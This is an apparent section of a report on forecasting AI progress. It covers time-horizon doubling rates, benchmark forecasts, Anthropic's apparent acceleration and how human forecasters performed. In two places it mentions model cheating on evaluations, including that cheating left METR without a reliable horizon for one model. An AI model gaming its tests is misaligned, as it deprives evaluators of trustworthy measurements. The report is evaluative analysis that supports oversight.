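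These results are disappointing only if you expected progress on software tasks to carry over fully to research. Newsroom America links the rapid gains in code and maths to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. In METR's November 2026 tests, models were still worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have, so the results are evidence of a lower starting point rather than a lack of progress.

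### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to infer traits they can't observe directly, such as extraversion. Kearns argues that AI researchers too often treat a score on a maths benchmark as if it were mathematical ability. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's results drastically, which should not happen if the test measures arithmetic.

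Combining many benchmarks reduces noise, but the combined score can still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists have used the statistical methods they apply to human intelligence to look for the abilities behind benchmark results. Kearns found that the main factor in these analyses was largely a proxy for model size, and makes the same criticism of the main dimension in Ruan and colleagues' method.

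Kearns's alternative estimates size and ability separately. It uses size to help predict each ability, then uses the abilities to predict the scores, allowing for measurement error. On a large set of public leaderboard results, this method fitted the data better than the social scientists' approach and removed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' approach.

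A test score can rise with model size and still measure capability, since larger models often are more capable. Children's reading scores rise with age, yet reading tests still measure reading. But an assessor who already has an estimate of a model's compute learns little from a score that mostly reflects its size, and counts the same evidence twice if they treat the two as independent. An assessor relying on such a score would also be slow to notice a small model with an unusual and dangerous skill.

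### When a test should outweigh the trend

How much weight a test deserves usually depends more on elicitation and task realism than on the number of questions. Pimpale and colleagues' best forecasts of record-setting models had a typical error of 8.2 points. Chance alone gives a 400-question test an error of about 2.5 points, and if that were its only error, the precision rule would give the test 91% of the weight. If weak elicitation or unrealistic tasks could plausibly move the score by another 8 points, the test's share would drop to 49%.

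A low score can therefore outweigh a worrying forecast only if the evaluator has dealt with those other errors. The questions need to be new, private and hard enough that the model fails some of them. The score should have stopped rising with extra tokens, better tools and further training. Someone must have checked the runs for cheating, and the tasks have to resemble the harm in question. InnovationEval meets most of these conditions, so it is better evidence than any trend line about whether Sol or Fable 5 could do this kind of research alone.

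A high score needs less supporting evidence than a low one, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. If evaluators watch a model break into a well-defended test network, and the records rule out a leaked solution or help from a person, they should accept that the model has this ability, even if its compute and developer's history suggested it wouldn't.

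## Extending trends in measured performance

A test result describes one model. With results from a series of models, a forecaster can plot them by release date and extend the line to models that nobody has built yet, which turns measured performance into a trajectory signal. For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon, the calculation is:

*future horizon = current horizon × 2*<sup>t/d</sup>

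Here *t* is the time until the forecast date and *d* is the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours when Anthropic released it in late November 2025, 13 months before the end of 2026. If horizons double every seven months, 13 months is 1.9 doublings and the forecast is about 18 hours. If they double every four months, it is 3.25 doublings and the forecast is about 48 hours.

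An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Those two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.6 after 13 months and 6.9 after 26. An error in the starting point multiplies every forecast by the same factor. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, so the 18-hour forecast could have been from 10 to 44 hours. Starting from a line fitted to many models, instead of from the latest model alone, reduces this error.

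### How fast time horizons have grown

In its original analysis in March 2025, METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its larger set of tasks. The table gives the doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Larger set of 228 tasks |
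|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth by a factor of 3.6 per year, 131 days a factor of 7, and 89 days a factor of 17. The shortest doubling times are estimated from the fewest models.

The new tasks account for part of the difference between the columns. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper because the GPT-4 models are early points and GPT-5 is a late one. But growth since 2024 was already much faster than the long-run trend on the original tasks.

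Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes suggests another explanation for the fast growth, which is that longer tasks in this range may have been little harder for models. The horizon grew from 3.6 minutes for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 3.8 months, mostly within the easy range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, entirely above that range, it doubled every 3.7 months. Growth was about as fast when the doublings got harder, so the easy range can't explain all of it, although a comparison of three models is rough.

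The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that would move the date of reaching any given horizon by about five months. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

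Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. Small changes in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields of work but very different horizons, so someone assessing a different skill can more safely reuse the growth rate than the horizon length.

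### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Starting from the original estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, her median implies a doubling time of 5.6 months, and 40 hours implies 4.3 months. Two weeks later, METR published a new central estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, which is also 4.3 months and so matches her fast scenario.

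In February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. By March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate alone was weak evidence against her forecast, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A doubling time of seven months would have predicted 6.4 hours and one of four months 7.7 hours, both within that range.

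Results on individual tasks were more persuasive. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. To reach 100 hours from 12 in February, it would have to double about every three and a half months.

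Cotra also gave a reason why growth might speed up further. People can rarely split a one-hour debugging task between them, but they routinely divide a month-long project into pieces. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might handle projects of any length, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably would not fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. But she saw no solid trend left that would rule out full automation of AI research that year, and put the chance at about 10%.

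It may be impossible to tell which of her two forecasts was better, because cheating left METR without a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to check. In January the top score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 by the end of December. The best score in September was 166, about two points above that trend. The index can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate, so it has not hit a ceiling as METR's tasks did.

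### Forecasting scores on agent benchmarks

A benchmark score can't grow exponentially because it stops at 100%. Pimpale and colleagues dealt with this in February 2025 by forecasting in two steps:

*rating = c × release date + d*

*score = 1 / (1 + e*<sup>−(a × rating + b)</sup>*)*

The rating comes from users' votes on Chatbot Arena and has no maximum. The researchers fitted the first line only to models that set a record when they came out. They fitted the second to all their models, assuming that a given rating means the same thing for record-setters as for others. Record-setting models are scarce, so this gave them more data for the second step.

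Their backtest covered six versions of the method. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through users' ratings | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through general ability on other benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which uses release date to predict users' ratings and those ratings to predict performance, because the necessary data were public for nearly every leading model. Some of the backtest's test periods were only two months long, so it gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

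They then applied the method to SWE-Bench Verified and two other agent benchmarks, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking challenges. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1.

The low-elicitation forecasts assumed a simple set-up with two command shells, a file editor and at most 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecasts also used the best published results, which often relied on tools built for the specific benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one.

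| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast | Result by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | Over 1 |

The first result is the score that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Planned Obsolescence reports the other two. The best models had scored above 1 on RE-Bench, and Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic reimplemented from a 40-task benchmark, apparently Cybench.

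The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-Bench was six points too high, well within the backtest's typical error. The one for Cybench was 16 points too low. The researchers had noted that far less effort had gone into elicitation on Cybench, so the old scores probably understated what models could do. METR had also spent little effort on elicitation for RE-Bench. A smooth trend in poorly elicited scores can still be a bad guide to what the next models will do with better elicitation. The researchers also warned that nearly all their data predated reasoning models, so their forecasts might be too conservative.

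The forecasters gave wide date ranges, and the events came early in them. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, and scores reached 1 about a year before that central date. They expected Cybench scores to reach 90% in December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029, and Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark by April 2026.

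A developer might have needed eight months to build safeguards against a model with that level of hacking skill. If it had planned around the central date, it would have started work in April 2026, just as the first such model arrived. It would have finished on time by planning around the early end of the interval and starting in August 2025.

### Claude Mythos Preview's jump

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, citing its hacking ability, which critics accused the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale, using the ECI's method. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval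 of one to five.

Some critics had said the two models were about equal, which was true of an early version of Mythos Preview. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger, but several older benchmarks didn't show the difference because both models already scored near the maximum. It did show up in newer tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks.

Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview's advance in finding software flaws unclear. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use to find them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending, so the rise is weaker evidence of ability than the benchmark scores are. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined,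 Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Even a company that followed the trend correctly would have had trouble with a model that arrived seven months ahead of it. If safeguards take eight months and the company starts work on them eight months before the trend reaches the threshold, the model arrives one month into that work.

The right response to a jump depends on whether it is a one-off or the start of faster growth. Suppose a model is seven months ahead of the old trend. If the jump was a one-off, for example because the developer trained an unusually large model, later models will also be about seven months ahead. If the rate of progress has doubled, a model released six months later will be 13 months ahead. It usually takes two or three more releases to tell which has happened. Until then, a cautious developer should plan for faster growth.

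### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, used the company's internal data to estimate how quickly it was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and examined records of benchmark scores, compute and staffing. METR concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their earlier rate, which it measured between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

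The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is right, a forecaster who kept extending the old trend would be about 11 months behind after one year.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. This range is wider than the 95% interval, which reflects uncertainty within only one method. METR suggested that the estimate of 1.4 could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

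The choice of models matters in any such test. Epoch AI checked for acceleration in several measures by repeating its analysis with different selections, such as only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the trend line steeper and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

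METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI helping with the research, though other factors probably influenced the initial rise in late 2025. Readers can't check that estimate because Anthropic redacted the underlying details about research gains, bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions, so its judgement deserves weight, but outsiders mostly have to take it on trust.

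In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation, that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. When reasoning models doubled the rate at which the best ECI scores rose in 2024, almost all of the gain came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores kept rising at their old pace until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor. This explanation would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since OpenAI's progress had already sped up during METR's baseline period.

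The two explanations lead to different forecasts. OpenAI's progress stayed roughly steady at its new rate after 2024, so if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's should too. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models will speed up the research that produces the next ones, and progress should keep accelerating. METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025 is compatible with both. Another year of scores would help show which is right, but that is longer than the lead time of many safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research (see the section on laws and safety rules).

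*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall rate of progress. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates from training compute and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before to double the total rate. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

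Research requires compute for experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra assumed a two- to threefold improvement in methods, which requires four to nine times as much labour. She raised this to perhaps ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and labour and experiments are weighted equally only for convenience.

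### Coding speed-up and revenue as alternatives

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such an AI would need. In an early 2026 update, the group said METR's revised horizons were one reason Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

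By August the group considered this method seriously flawed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) argues that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. If horizons double every four months, requiring a one-year horizon instead of a one-month horizon delays the forecast by 14 months. The type of task adds to the ambiguity. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but 90% horizons of only hours or days.

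Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will take less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If each instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in the same 40 months. The two curves are nearly identical for the first few doublings, so past data are little help in choosing between them.

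The group's preferred alternative is coding speed-up, the factor by which AI increases the pace of software engineers at leading companies. A factor of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

*time to arrival = d × log₂((needed speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))*

Kokotajlo's medians were a current speed-up of 2, a needed speed-up of 20 and a doubling time *d* of five months. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Raising the needed speed-up to 32 delays it by less than four months. The choice of end point therefore matters much less here than it does when extrapolating time horizons.

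The current speed-up matters more, since starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would make the forecast a year later. A METR study measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. Self-reports are better evidence about growth than about the level, because if staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. In the surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly because Mythos Preview was above trend and partly out of deference to other researchers.

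The other alternative is revenue, which reflects what customers will pay for and doesn't saturate. But the combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been multiplying by three to four each year and Anthropic's by ten. If a company growing tenfold a year starts with a third of the revenue and one growing 3.5-fold has the rest, the total grows 5.7 times in the first year and 7.3 times in the second, purely because the faster-growing company has become a larger share.

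All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each method estimates only the effective compute required. The same model then forecasts when companies will reach it, so an error in that model would move all three dates together. Better methods had made the three forecasters more confident, but they still disagreed. Their overall medians, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

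### Extrapolating by date or by compute

Forecasters who extend a trend over time assume that everything behind past progress will keep growing at the same rate. If they extend a trend over compute instead, they assume that each tenfold increase in compute will keep having the same effect on performance. They also need an estimate of how much compute the next model will use, which outsiders rarely know.

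Trends over time and trends over training compute fail in different circumstances. Suppose compute and better methods each contribute one doubling of the time horizon a year, so the horizon doubles every six months. If a chip shortage halves the contribution from compute, the doubling time becomes eight months, but a forecaster extending the old trend over time will still expect six. A forecast based on training compute alone can miss gains from better methods. It would have missed Anthropic's acceleration, which METR found was not explained by faster growth in compute. A forecast based on date would also have missed the acceleration at first, but the gap between predicted and measured performance would have grown with each new model.

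Someone inside a company can combine the two. Suppose the company in the first section doubled its compute for each of its last four models, and half of each improvement came from compute. Extending the trend by date predicts another improvement of the same size. But the company has tripled its compute for its next model, which is about 1.6 doublings, so the next improvement should be about 29% larger than the previous ones.

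## How human forecasters of AI have done

Human forecasters can use judgement to weigh evidence that a trend line based on one series of past results leaves out, such as a company's spending, its new staff or a promising method. Since 2022, several organisations have asked large groups of people to forecast AI progress in numbers and dates, and enough of those forecasts have come due to compare them with what happened.

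### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, held a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that resolved first. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI later achieved.

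| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single piece of evidence of average strength, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

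Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts had also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, but they were wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts look accurate whenever the field moves fast.

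Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the four AI results.

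### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast that year's AI progress. Most of the 421 participants came through social media and a newsletter. Many were early in their AI careers, and half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

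Three of the questions used benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast with a formula at around the same time, so the human forecasts can be compared directly with the formula's.

| Benchmark | Median forecaster | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The formula was slightly closer on the first two and much worse on RE-Bench, where it assumed a simple set-up for the models. The median forecaster was 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. The FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and forecasts made before the announcement were too low and those made after were too high.

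The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty fairly well on benchmarks. For each benchmark, 70% to 87% of the forecasters' 80% ranges contained the result. Only 58% of their ranges for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did. The median forecast was $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the revenue error came from old data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. Measured as a ratio, nearly half of the miss came from the old figure and the rest from faster growth than forecasters expected.

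The survey questions closest to dangerous capabilities were about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

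Three questions are too few to show that forecasters lack skill, but Epoch AI identifies a specific mistake on biological and chemical weapons. Forecasters seem to have been right to doubt that models could invent new threats, but they were wrong to doubt that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Even a 30% chance of such help would have justified preparing safeguards that cost less than 30% of the loss they would prevent.

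### The LEAP panel

FRI's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy institutes, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. For most quantities, panellists gave a median and a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. FRI paid experts up to $2,000 a year and offered prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward people for stating what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

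The experts who accepted FRI's invitation may differ from those who declined. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who answered. Reweighting the answers to match the invited group hardly changed the results. Experts from different fields also gave similar forecasts, so there is little evidence from the panel that working at an AI company leads to a different view.

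The panel's first survey asked for forecasts of the best score on FrontierMath, which was then 19%. The median expert forecast 31% for the end of 2025, 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for the end of 2030. The public's medians were 27%, 38% and 50%, and the superforecasters' were close to the experts'. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 41%, which was within the median expert's range. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress and sits on the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. That was already above the top of the median expert's range for the end of 2030, which was 93%.

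Todd gives his own forecasts as 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. If those dates are right, the first forecast appears to be more than 60 points too low. But the panel's question asked about 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so his 32% may have been for 1 January 2026, when the score was about 41%. That would make it about nine points too low. Either way, his forecast for 2030 was much too slow.

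In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

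Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high.

### Famous mathematics problems

Forecasters were furthest off on original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences were surveyed on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

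The LEAP panel did better on a slightly easier question, which also counted cases where AI helped substantially. In mid-2025 its median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. An event with a 20% chance isn't very surprising, so this forecast was far less wrong than the researchers' date. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

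In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Murphy and colleagues report that this was the most common reason optimistic panellists gave in writing for their forecasts, while most sceptics ignored or dismissed it. One sceptic cited the Clay institute's president, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 20 months after the claim, two months later than the DeepMind head had suggested.

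### Predictions by company leaders

Todd thinks company leaders were the main group to overestimate AI progress, and only slightly. Things they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record for public figures. It counts four misses among the five predictions it had settled by August 2026, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site collects the most prominent claims and treats a miss by a few months the same as a miss by decades. For someone planning safeguards, a prediction that comes true a year late can still be more useful than one that is 28 years too late.

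But AI company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their claims or define them precisely enough to score. They also have an incentive to impress investors. Todd worked out his correction after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new predictions. Amodei said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things, so his prediction runs until the end of 2027.

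*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is easier to check because it contains many numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though other ways of averaging gave up to 84%. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at 70 to 90%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed a year away would take 16 months. The authors were grading their own work. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, though. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

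### Where forecasters were right to expect little

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Even Todd, who expected much faster progress in capabilities than most people, wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. The LEAP panel also forecast modest effects over a longer period. Its median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. In May 2025, Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. This has not happened so far, but the period he gave runs until 2030.

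Use of AI at work grew somewhat faster than expected. Most LEAP panellists thought that AI would assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Public concern grew more slowly than expected. The AI Digest forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

AI capabilities and their effects can change at very different speeds. A forecaster who correctly predicted AI's effect on jobs has not shown that they can predict how soon a model will be able to exploit software flaws.

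### The two mistakes that Todd identified

Todd traces his slow forecasts to two mistakes. First, in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. This resembles correcting for regression to the mean, which is sound when an unusual result is partly luck. But the faster trend had a known cause, reasoning models, and that cause was still present.

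The LEAP panel seems to have made the same mistake a year later in its time-horizon forecasts. An increase in the 80% horizon from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original long-run trend. METR had already published a faster doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 5.8 hours by December. The median expert also expected the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030, a sharp slowdown even from the seven-month trend.

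Todd's second mistake was to read gains in test scores on a linear scale. A rise from 2% to 4% looks much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, but both are doublings and can take the same time under steady progress. Someone who treats the early gain as only two points will expect a later gain of the same size, from 10% to 12%.

FrontierMath can be used to check both explanations. The best score rose from 1% in June 2024 to the 19% that panellists saw as their starting point. The table extends that rise in two ways, by adding the same number of percentage points each month and by adding the same amount of log-odds, the scale used in the regressions on released models.

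| Date | Median expert | Equal points | Equal log-odds | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 34% | 77% | 41% |
| September 2026 | About 40% (interpolated) | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 77% | Over 99% | Not yet known |

The median expert's forecast was below even the straight line, so reading scores on a linear scale can't fully explain why it was too low. Experts must also have expected progress to slow down, and some wrote that the fastest gains were already over. At the end of 2025, the log-odds line was 36 points too high and the experts were only ten points too low, so a comparison then would have favoured the experts' judgement over the formula. By September 2026, the log-odds line was close to the actual score.

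Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

### Should forecasters now expect faster progress?

Moving every forecast in the AI Digest survey towards faster progress would have improved those for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but made those for SWE-bench and public concern worse.

Older records are also mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back, six years later, at a survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications. Raising every forecast by the same amount would have made the computing and publication forecasts less accurate.

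The scored questions also favour things that are easy to measure. Many forecasts are about benchmarks, partly because benchmarks come with a number and a date, and developers work hard to raise those same numbers. Broader questions are harder to ask. LEAP gave panellists three scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each one in that year. The average expert's answer for "rapid progress" was 23%, but someone certain of moderate progress could also give that answer if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss this problem, and FRI revised its report in response.

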